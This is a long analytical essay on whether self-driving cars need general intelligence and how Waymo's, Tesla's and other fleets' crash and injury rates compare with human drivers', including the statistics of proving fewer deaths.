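Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, gives the most detailed account of what driving systems without general intelligence lack. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she distinguishes two ways of making sense of a scene. Drivers reason bottom-up when they build a picture of the world from what they sense, and top-down when they use their expectations to fill in what their senses miss. When snow hides part of a lane marking, for example, a person infers from the visible pieces where the rest must be. Cummings argues that machine learning does only bottom-up reasoning.

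She places driving tasks on a ladder on which uncertainty grows at each step:

| Level | What the driver does | Cummings's example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Acts automatically after practice | Staying between lane lines |
| Rule | Picks a stored procedure and follows it | Stopping at a stop sign |
| Knowledge | Uses a mental model to fill gaps | Recognising a stop sign behind leaves |
| Expertise | Relies on judgement where no rule is clear | Facing several signs that conflict |

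Engineers often respond to a failure at the knowledge level by collecting more pictures, for example of half-hidden signs. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it is practical, because each new sensor and each new set of conditions requires more data. But she accepts that most driving may involve only the lower levels. Whether a system that is weak at the higher levels could still match human drivers' injury record depends on what share of injuries arises at those levels, and Cummings does not estimate that share.

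Cummings's crash examples are weaker evidence than they first seem. In one, a truck driver slowly reversed towards a driverless shuttle, expecting it to back up as a human driver would. The shuttle stayed put and the vehicles collided. Cummings attributes the crash to the shuttle having no rule for the situation and no ability to reason about it, but she also notes that it couldn't drive in reverse. A reverse gear and a simple instruction to move away from approaching vehicles would have made the collision much less likely.

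A second example comes from IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which Cummings wrote after working as a safety adviser at NHTSA. In June 2022, a robotaxi run by Cruise was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car would also turn. The robotaxi stopped in the middle of the intersection, where the other car hit it, injuring passengers in both. Cummings considers this a failure of judgement under uncertainty, but she also reports that the oncoming car was going too fast to make the turn, so a check against basic physics could have ruled out the prediction. The crash is better evidence that a car can't always stay safe by stopping when its software is unsure what another car will do.

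Mitchell's essay discusses a program in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, challenged researchers to build software with the cognitive abilities of an 18-month-old child. She thought somebody would probably train a program to pass the tests without the general intelligence that lets a baby pass them. This helps the other side, because if software can pass a test of common sense without having any, it might also be able to drive well without it. Her best reply is that driving, unlike DARPA's tests, presents an unlimited number of situations.

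She still draws this distinction. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says she never dreamed that training on human language and images would take AI as far as it has. But she warns against "performance without competence", as when a student has memorised one solution and fails on a slightly different problem. An injury record measures only performance. She also argues that a job is more than a series of separate tasks. She says AI systems can beat doctors on tests of reading scans, yet there is still a shortage of radiologists. Much of the disagreement about driving is over whether it resembles reading a scan or doing a radiologist's whole job.

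### What precise distance sensors can do

The sensor claim rests on a calculation that requires no knowledge of what an object is. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay τ before its brakes take hold and a deceleration b after that, needs a stopping distance of

d = vτ + v²/(2b)

With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car's stopping distance is about 15 metres at 25 miles per hour and about 75 metres at 65. If lidar reliably measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, a conventional controller can keep the stopping distance shorter than that. The car then won't run into anything stationary ahead of it, whether the obstacle is a snowman or a landslide. Engineers know how to test such a controller thoroughly, but they cannot give the same kind of guarantee for a large neural network.

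A car with only cameras has to infer distances from images, and according to the sensor claim, it will also need insight into people's intentions to make up for what it cannot measure. Musk starts from a similar observation but favors the camera-only design. He argues that people built the road system for eyes and brains, so a car should have cameras and a neural network, and he told investors that this approach could be "dramatically safer than the average person". If the sensor claim is right, Tesla has chosen the sensors that require the most intelligence from the driving system.

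When people first made this argument, they could also object that lidar was too expensive and too weak in bad weather to be practical. Waymo's commercial fleet has since made the cost objection out of date. Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's Thirumalai called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" that helps the company get adequate data in all conditions, including extreme weather. Independent results from snow and heavy rain would be more persuasive.

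Precise distance measurements also don't show that a child is about to follow a ball, or prevent another vehicle from hitting a car that has stopped in the wrong place, as happened to a Cruise car. A car that brakes for every object it measures will brake for pigeons and paper bags, which makes it more likely to be hit from behind. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice the rate of rear-end collisions of cars with human drivers, though that was in 2023 and covered several companies' systems.

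The construction-zone incidents also count against the sensor claim, because a cone's meaning depends on what the person who placed it intended. Waymo's cars have lidar, and the cones were solid objects at measurable distances, but the cars drove between them because the software didn't treat the row as a closure.

Another Cruise crash gives the sensor claim some support. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to Cummings, Cruise said that its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. A simple controller that could overrule the learned software might have prevented the collision. Comparing the injury records of camera-only and lidar fleets would test more directly how much the sensors matter.

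### The missing premise

A machine with general intelligence could presumably learn to drive, but that doesn't show that driving requires general intelligence. Supporters of the AGI-complete claim have to establish that requirement, which is the whole dispute. Examples of people using common sense at the wheel don't establish it, because they show only how people drive.

The word "complete" comes from computer science. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so that solving it would solve them all. Proving that driving is AGI-complete in this sense would require showing that every intellectual task can be translated into a driving task.

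Viliam jokingly did something similar in a comment under kraemahz's post. In Viliam's scenario, a barrier with two gates suddenly appears in front of a fast-moving car. Notices on the gates state that driving through one will cause X and driving through the other will cause Y. Any ethical question about whether X or Y is better then becomes a question about which way to steer. The same trick would work for mathematics, with a conjecture on one gate and its negation on the other. A driver who always chose correctly would have to be able to answer any question posed this way.

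No such gates exist, and an injury record covers only the situations that cars encounter. Even if handling every conceivable road scene requires general intelligence, matching human drivers' injury record might not.

To show that matching human drivers' injury record requires general intelligence, a supporter would have to show that unforeseen situations cause a large share of injuries, that slowing down or stopping wouldn't prevent most of that harm, and that specialised training carries over too poorly to those situations to help. Marcus's examples don't establish the first point. He reported no injuries from the car in concrete or from ten cars that stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their operator. Such failures are memorable but may not add to the injury-crash rate.

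The opposite inference is sounder, because if general intelligence would be enough for driving, a machine that cannot learn to drive does not have it. Marcus relies on this in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, where he cites the industry's slow progress after more than $100 billion of investment to argue that hopes of early AGI are unrealistic. Brooks reasons similarly about AGI dates. Marcus doesn't treat success as evidence of AGI, and writes in the same essay that a car whose operator frequently helps it from a call centre "has literally nothing to do with AGI". Cummings takes a similar view of current fleets. In *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (Physics Today, 2026), she says that no car is truly self-driving because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them.

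### Chess as a precedent

Experts have been wrong before about which tasks need general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess could beat everyone. He wrote that the programs that could "will be programs of general intelligence" and might say that they were bored with chess and would prefer to discuss poetry. After Deep Blue's first match against Garry Kasparov in 1996, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved this prediction. He noted that Deep Blue could find moves of extraordinary quality but couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?"

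Hofstadter agreed that he had been wrong to expect that a chess champion would need general intelligence. He said in February 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, just as flying doesn't require flapping wings. In 2007 he admitted that he wouldn't have guessed when a car would cross the Nevada desert by itself, but he thought the car was closer to a thermostat than to a human mind.

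Chess programs show that a task may not have to be done the way people do it, but they don't show that a system can drive safely without general intelligence. A chess program has complete information about the board and the legal moves, and it can calculate exactly what position each move will produce. Its developers can also let it lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone. A driving system has to estimate what is around it from imperfect measurements, and other road users may ignore the rules or do something the developers never considered.

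Marcus said in the 2016 interview that the brute-force methods behind Deep Blue would not extend to "driving in the streets". Simulation can partly replace practice games, but The Next Web (2020) quoted Musk as saying that any simulation is "necessarily a subset of the complexity of the real world". A simulation contains only the kinds of events that its makers thought of or recorded.

Davis also defended part of what Hofstadter meant. He argued that Kasparov won the 1996 match by stepping back from the game, finding Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploiting them. Thieves and vandals could study a robotaxi for weaknesses in the same way. But Deep Blue won the rematch a year later without acquiring Kasparov's power of abstraction, so a narrow system can sometimes become strong enough to beat opponents with broader intelligence.

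### The claim about driving everywhere

Matching human drivers' injury record on roads an operator has chosen doesn't weaken the claim about Level 5, because the operator can exclude the situations the claim rests on. A fleet could have an excellent record in Phoenix and still be unable to handle a mountain road after a landslide or a red light in Karachi. Pratt expected driverless cars to succeed first at low speeds in cities, where a car can usually stop in time and people learn that it may stop unexpectedly. He didn't regard that as a solution to driving in general, though he also said that nothing had shown the general problem to be impossible.

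Someone who limits the claim to Level 5 should say in advance which roads or conditions a narrow system will fail to handle. Marcus did this in 2016 when he named snow, rain and the driving style of New York. If fleets match human drivers' injury record in one such condition after another with software that can still only drive, the claim will cover less and less of what people mean by driving. Freeway construction zones are a good current candidate for this test, because people drive through them every day and Waymo has already tried to correct its software for them.

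## How driverless fleets' injury rates compare with human drivers'

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough crashes and miles for a serious test of parity.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo compares the crashes in its federal reports with human drivers' crashes in state police records, after adjusting the human rate for where its cars drive and for unreported injury crashes. By this method, the company had 0.67 vehicles in injury crashes per million rider-only miles through June 2026, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove, that amounts to about 182 vehicles in injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 at the benchmark rate, so Waymo reports 82 percent fewer.

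The company plots 95 percent confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in the number of crashes. There were enough crashes that chance has little effect on the result, and an exact Poisson interval, a standard calculation for counts of rare events, puts the reduction between 79 and 85 percent.

Waymo's rate for crashes with a serious injury or a death is 0.01 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers, or 95 percent fewer. Its percentages imply that its cars had three such crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The same calculation gives a range of 85 to 99 percent for the reduction. Waymo relies on police reports to grade these crashes, and if it can't get a report in time, it lists the severity as unknown. Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would lower the reduction to about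 90 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the conclusion that Waymo has far fewer serious crashes is fairly safe. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone.

The results for injury crashes differ a good deal between cities:

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
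| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Most of the variation comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's injury-crash rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo therefore compares better with human drivers in San Francisco, even though its injury-crash rate is slightly higher there than in Phoenix. For anyone who doubts the 82 percent figure, the human benchmark deserves more scrutiny than Waymo's crash count.

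Waymo's lead over human drivers has hardly changed as its fleet has grown. Its staff found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo's update at 170 million miles reported 82 percent fewer. Each total includes the earlier miles, so a steady percentage can hide worse recent results. But the miles driven since the 170-million-mile update make up more than a third of the present total, and the overall figure is still 82 percent, so the reduction over those miles must also have been roughly 80 percent.

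A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the team split the comparison into eleven groups of crash types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo uses the same methods for its current figures.

The benchmark leaves out freeways, but Waymo doesn't make clear whether its 271.3 million miles include any freeway driving. Electrek reported that public freeway rides began in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in late 2025, and The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* says Waymo withdrew from highways on May 19, 2026, so some freeway driving took place during the period the data covers. The effect is probably small. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways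 and produced no injury crashes, the rate on surface streets would be 0.74 per million miles, still 80 percent below the benchmark.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo (2025) explains that ride-hailing trips cluster in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. To account for this, the company divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate by the miles Waymo drives in each one. When it introduced this method in October 2024, the human injury benchmark rose 29 percent, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

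Removing the adjustments shows how much of Waymo's lead they create. (The rows without weighting assume that it still raises the benchmark by 29 percent, which may no longer be exact.)

| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| No allowance for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% fewer |
| No weighting by location | about 2.9 | 77% fewer |
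| Neither adjustment | about 2.0 | 66% fewer |

The last row drops the allowance for unreported human crashes, which makes the comparison unfairly harsh on driverless fleets. Operators must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, so the row compares a nearly full count of their crashes with a partial count of human drivers' crashes. The allowance matters most in Los Angeles, where removing it reduces Waymo's lead from 65 percent to about 49 percent.

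Airbag deployments offer a good check because Waymo does not adjust that comparison for unreported crashes. Per million miles, its cars had 0.29 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, compared with 1.61 for human drivers. This is also 82 percent fewer. The weighting raised the airbag benchmark by 18 percent in 2024, and without it the difference is about 79 percent.

The benchmark is not adjusted for late-night driving, and this probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. The company told Autonomous Vehicle International that the share of its fleet's miles driven overnight is about four times the average human driver's.

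Waymo's own staff chose the methods, which could bias the results, but the company makes data available for outsiders to check. It identifies each crash it counts, so anyone can look it up in the federal files, and it publishes the miles driven in each half-square-mile cell. Waymo credits two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes it made in October 2024. In that release it added several injury crashes to its own count, including one in which a minibike tumbled into its car's lane after the rider had fallen off. The same release introduced the weighting that raised the human benchmark, so some revisions favoured Waymo and others did not.

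Every comparison depends on Waymo's mileage, which nobody outside the company has published a measurement of. But Waymo would have to be overstating its miles more than fivefold for its true injury rate to be as high as the human benchmark.

Waymo's publicity somewhat overstates its data. Waymo (2026) restates the difference of 841 crashes as "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. The estimate of 841 depends on the benchmark and would fall to about 510 without the allowance for unreported crashes.

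### An outside count by the insurers' institute

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers merged duplicates among 1,692 federal records to get 977 incidents, then removed those that weren't real crashes, didn't happen on a public road or didn't involve the automation. They could assess 736 of the remaining incidents.

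Waymo added unreported crashes to the human total, whereas the researchers also removed some crashes from the automated vehicles' total. They read the description of each crash and kept it if "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police. A crash that set off an airbag always counted, but one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene usually didn't. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they kept doubtful cases. This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver aboard.

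Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28, which is 81 percent lower than the human rate of 1.49. IIHS president David Harkey concluded in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

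The 68 percent figure includes crashes that only damaged property, in which Waymo's lead over human drivers was 63 percent, so it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82 percent. On injuries, the two studies found almost the same lead, although IIHS's rates are less than half of Waymo's for both the fleet and the human drivers. The two methods, adding unreported crashes to one side of the comparison and removing minor ones from the other, produced about the same ratio.

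In San Francisco, Waymo's most difficult city, IIHS found that Waymo's injury rate was about 76 percent lower than human drivers' (0.31 versus 1.27), but that it had only 35 percent fewer crashes overall. Waymo says that California police records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which would make the human crash total too low. That can't fully explain the smaller difference in crashes, since IIHS found a 71 percent reduction in Los Angeles using records from the same state.

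Waymo's current human-driver injury benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, about five times IIHS's 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest presumably reflects where in the region each group measured human driving. IIHS used drivers from the entire San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. IIHS's benchmark is therefore likely too low for the streets Waymo used, whereas Waymo's depends on a model of how risk varies from place to place. Waymo's fleet compares well with human drivers on injuries under either benchmark, but its 90 percent lead in San Francisco is less certain than the narrow statistical range, which reflects a large crash count, would suggest.

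In IIHS's preprint, Waymo's crash rate in Austin is 3 percent above the human rate (rounded to 4 in the press release), but this is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and, by its own figures, has had 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

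IIHS's study also has weaknesses. Seven of the 64 crashes had injuries of unknown severity or an unclear injury outcome, and the researchers listed them separately. Adding all seven to Waymo's injury crashes, and none of the equivalent human cases to the benchmark, would reduce Waymo's lead from 81 to about 72 percent. The study also used Waymo's own mileage figures, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE Checklist, so it is only partly independent of the company.

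The researchers also had to rely on descriptions that the operators wrote. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* repeated the exercise with a language model applying a written version of the test. Among 512 incidents in which the federal form named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not worth reporting, nearly always because the operator's description didn't mention the police. IIHS believes that its own screening erred on the cautious side. But its percentages imply that about 180 of the 736 crashes had some police involvement, slightly more than the 159 it kept. Scaling up Waymo's count to match would lower the overall reduction only from 68 to about 64 percent.

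### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims allow a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff wrote two studies comparing Waymo with human drivers, using third-party liability claims, which seek payment from the party said to be responsible. According to Waymo's summary, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims.

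Liability claims come closer than injury-crash rates to measuring how often the cars cause harm, because a driver who is rear-ended at a red light counts in a crash rate but would not normally face a claim. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is even larger in claims than in crash counts. A company that wanted to insure or promote robotaxis would welcome these findings, but insurers can also lose money if they misjudge the risk.

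*Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (CleanTechnica, 2026) suggested that Waymo's numbers might look less impressive next to those of new cars with modern driver-assistance features. Waymo's cars are recent models, while the human benchmark includes many old ones. The larger study also helps answer this objection. Swiss Re and Waymo compared the fleet with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found that Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer bodily-injury claims.

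The fall from 92 to 90 percent implies that the newer cars had about 20 percent fewer such claims than the average car. If they also had 20 percent fewer injury crashes, Waymo's lead in the latest data would shrink from 82 to about 78 percent. The newer cars date from 2018 to 2021, and current models may do better. Waymo cites research in which automatic emergency braking prevented about half of rear-end crashes, which make up roughly a quarter of all crashes. But preventing around 12 percent of crashes wouldn't bring human drivers close to the fleet's rate.

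### Empty cars, dry weather and slow streets

Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because many of its cars are empty when they crash. Of the 64 driverless crashes in IIHS's count, 31 involved a Waymo car with nobody in it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that, among the more serious reports, 28 percent of driverless vehicles' crashes led to an injury, compared with 66 percent of human drivers' crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when the vehicle had someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity.

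That percentage concerns injuries per crash, not Waymo's whole lead. IIHS's numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect on injuries per mile. Fifteen of the 33 crashes with occupied Waymo cars involved an injury or an unknown injury outcome, compared with six of the 31 with empty cars. If the rate for empty cars had matched the rate for occupied ones, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Counting unknown outcomes for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's lead would drop from 75 to 66 percent.

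Cars with no one inside do reduce injuries, so it is fair to count that benefit. But it is weaker evidence of how well the cars drive, and IIHS points out that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it. The airbag figures are better evidence of driving quality because, as Waymo explains, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Mild weather cannot explain Waymo's better record than human drivers in the same cities. Weather might still favor Waymo slightly if it suspended service in rain while people kept driving. IIHS found that about 5 percent of the human drivers' crashes and 3 percent of Waymo's happened on wet roads. Even if Waymo had never driven on a wet road, excluding all wet-road crashes from the human total would lower it by only about 5 percent. These figures provide very little evidence about winter driving in snowy cities such as Minneapolis.

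Road choice is a more serious concern. In IIHS's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. At least a fifth of the human drivers' crashes, but none of Waymo's, were on roads with limits above 45. The speed limit was missing for nearly a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. IIHS could not calculate crash rates by speed limit because nobody publishes how many miles are driven at each limit, but these shares suggest that the two groups drove on rather different streets, even with freeways excluded.

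The effect of this difference is unclear, because slow city streets have more junctions, pedestrians and parked cars, which may make crashes more frequent, while higher speeds make crashes more harmful. Waymo's weighting adjusts for the neighbourhood but not for the choice of street within a half-square-mile cell, so a car could keep to the quieter roads in a dangerous district. Slow streets are most likely to favour Waymo in the serious-injury comparison. Only a very strong effect would erase a lead of 80 or 90 percent, but an operator could not assume the same lead on fast suburban roads.

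### Tesla's first driverless miles

Tesla began reporting injury figures for its driverless robotaxis in October 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarizes the company's safety report. Between January 22 and October 18, Tesla's cars drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee aboard, including 862,000 miles at night and 113,000 in rain. About 2.1 million of the miles were in Austin and the rest in Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities. Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions over the same distance.

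Tesla's "people injured" figure covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla gives an example of a crash this excludes, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's injury-crash rate counts crashes regardless of fault, so by that measure Tesla had at least one injury crash.

One crash against 9.1 would still be a good result, a reduction of at least 39 percent after allowing for chance. The comparison is less favourable if Tesla's estimate for human drivers includes every injury crash they were in, while its own figure includes only those where its car struck first. This may well be the case, because the estimate works out at 2.9 per million miles, close to the 3.25 that Waymo uses for all injury crashes in Austin. Only one vehicle makes first contact in a two-vehicle collision, so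 the matching human figure would then be nearer 4.5 crashes than 9.1. A fleet with a true rate 20 percent below the human one would have about a 1 in 40 chance of recording no such crashes, which leaves a thin case for parity.

Tesla's schedule also made the task easier. In early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), the service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., which excludes the hours when humans drive worst. Tesla announced its millionth driverless mile on September 3, so about two-thirds of the 3.1 million miles came in the next six and a half weeks. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA is examining reports of the cars speeding near schools, although none of those incidents involved a collision or an injury.

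The 3.11 million miles also exclude Tesla cars with safety monitors and test versions of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, with a person at the wheel, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article its staff produced with AI. In September, those test cars had two crashes with minor injuries, one of which led to a hospital visit. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell whether the software or the test driver was to blame. Leaving these cars out of a driverless record is reasonable, and Waymo does the same with its supervised miles. AutoGuide also counted 43 federal crash reports for the robotaxi service, with a median speed of 1 mile per hour before the crash, which suggests that most were trivial.

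Earlier criticism of Tesla relied on such reports. In February 2026, Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) reported an Electrek analysis that found 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, nearly all with a safety monitor aboard. That is one crash every 57,000 miles, whereas Tesla estimates that human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles. In *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, Boshouwers describes an earlier version of the analysis with a similar result and notes that the monitors had presumably prevented some crashes.

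The fourfold figure is probably too high because it compares minor contacts that an operator must report with collisions that people may never report. IIHS judged only 22 percent of automated vehicles' reported crashes serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, its fleet, with help from its monitors, would have had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, or 3.9 per million, close to IIHS's human rate of 3.48 in Austin. Early filings can also be incomplete, as Tesla later amended one of its reports to add an injury that needed hospital treatment.

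Even the driverless record is too short to rank Tesla against Waymo. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 per million miles, a fleet would average about two injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, so none or one would not be unusual. UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* reports a newer total of more than 10 million miles. But Tesla did not say whether that total includes supervised driving, so nobody can yet use it to calculate a driverless injury rate.

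### Fleets without published mileage

IIHS judged that Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police between July 2021 and December 2024, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS did not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it lacked comparable mileage data. Cruise would have needed to drive about 14 million driverless miles in 2023 to match the rate IIHS calculated for human drivers around San Francisco that year, compared with the 9.1 million miles Waymo drove.

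Amazon-owned Zoox had 53 crashes in the sample, of which IIHS thought ten might have been reported to the police. None fell into IIHS's driverless category, so they can't be used to measure how Zoox's cars perform without a driver. The American studies also leave out robotaxis in China, such as Baidu's, because the federal reporting order covers only crashes on American roads. Waymo's good record can't be assumed to apply to any of these fleets, since Cruise had a permit to carry passengers in the same city as Waymo and used similar sensors, yet its cars were taken out of service.

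## How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they are in fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers, but deaths are too rare to show yet whether they are also in fewer fatal crashes. American road crashes in 2024 injured about 62 people for each one they killed, so a fleet needs to drive about 62 times as far to record a given number of deaths as to record the same number of injuries.

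A good injury record suggests a good record on deaths but doesn't prove it. Waymo lists speeding, impaired driving, distracted driving and unbelted passengers as the top causes of fatal collisions, and says it designs its system to reduce or eliminate them. If that works, the fleet could compare even better with human drivers on deaths than on injuries, but it could compare worse if its remaining mistakes are rare but tend to happen at high speed.

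### The no-death rule

Suppose deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, independently of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. To show with 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below r, a fleet must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate r would have only a 5 percent chance of doing the same:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

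This comes to about 272 million miles at the estimated 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and 252 million at the 2024 rate of 1.19. It would be 230 million at a rate of 1.3.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and about 1.3 million miles of automated driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

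Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are almost exactly the distance the rule requires if nobody has died. Each death raises that distance, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.3 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 230 million |
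| 1 | 431 million | 365 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 484 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 596 million |

### Measuring a difference

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's death rate with some precision, or to show that it was 20 percent lower than human drivers'. These distances are much longer:

| What the miles would show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
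|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo's mileage exceeds every figure in the injury column and falls just short of the smallest figure for deaths. (Kalra and Paddock counted injured people on all American roads, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

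The 8.8 billion figure comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. The relative random error in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so an estimate within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many.

For the last row of the table, the formula is

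n = f × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − f))²

where h is the human death rate per mile and f is the fleet's. The 1.645 limits the risk of declaring the fleet safer when it isn't to 5 percent, and the 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The miles needed rise steeply as f approaches h. For a fleet only 5 percent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock got 215 billion miles.

A much safer fleet needs far fewer miles. The formula isn't reliable for such a fleet because it approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which works poorly when there are only a handful. An exact calculation shows that a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87 percent chance of having no more than two deaths over about 580 million miles. That would be enough to show that its rate was below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

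That distance no longer looks impossible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) puts Waymo's total in its four main areas at 170.7 million miles through December 2025. By the end of June the total for the same areas was 262.7 million, so the cars drove about 92 million miles there in six months. At that pace the fleet would pass 580 million in early 2028. RAND's pessimism still applies to proving small improvements, and to companies that want proof before they carry any passengers.

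The human death rate also changes while the miles accumulate. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline to better vehicle design. It has since risen and fallen back to about the 2013 level. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known number to keep their estimates as low as possible, and they say that allowing for uncertainty in it would require even more miles.

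### Three fatal crashes

By early October 2026, three fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo. All three Waymos were empty, and the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of the crashes.

The first was in San Francisco, where a collision of at least five vehicles killed one person and a pet. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), a human driver hit the Waymo from behind while it was stopped in traffic. The newspaper dates the crash only to January, but it must have happened by January 2025, because it came before a fatal crash in Arizona that year. In the Arizona crash, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider into the road.

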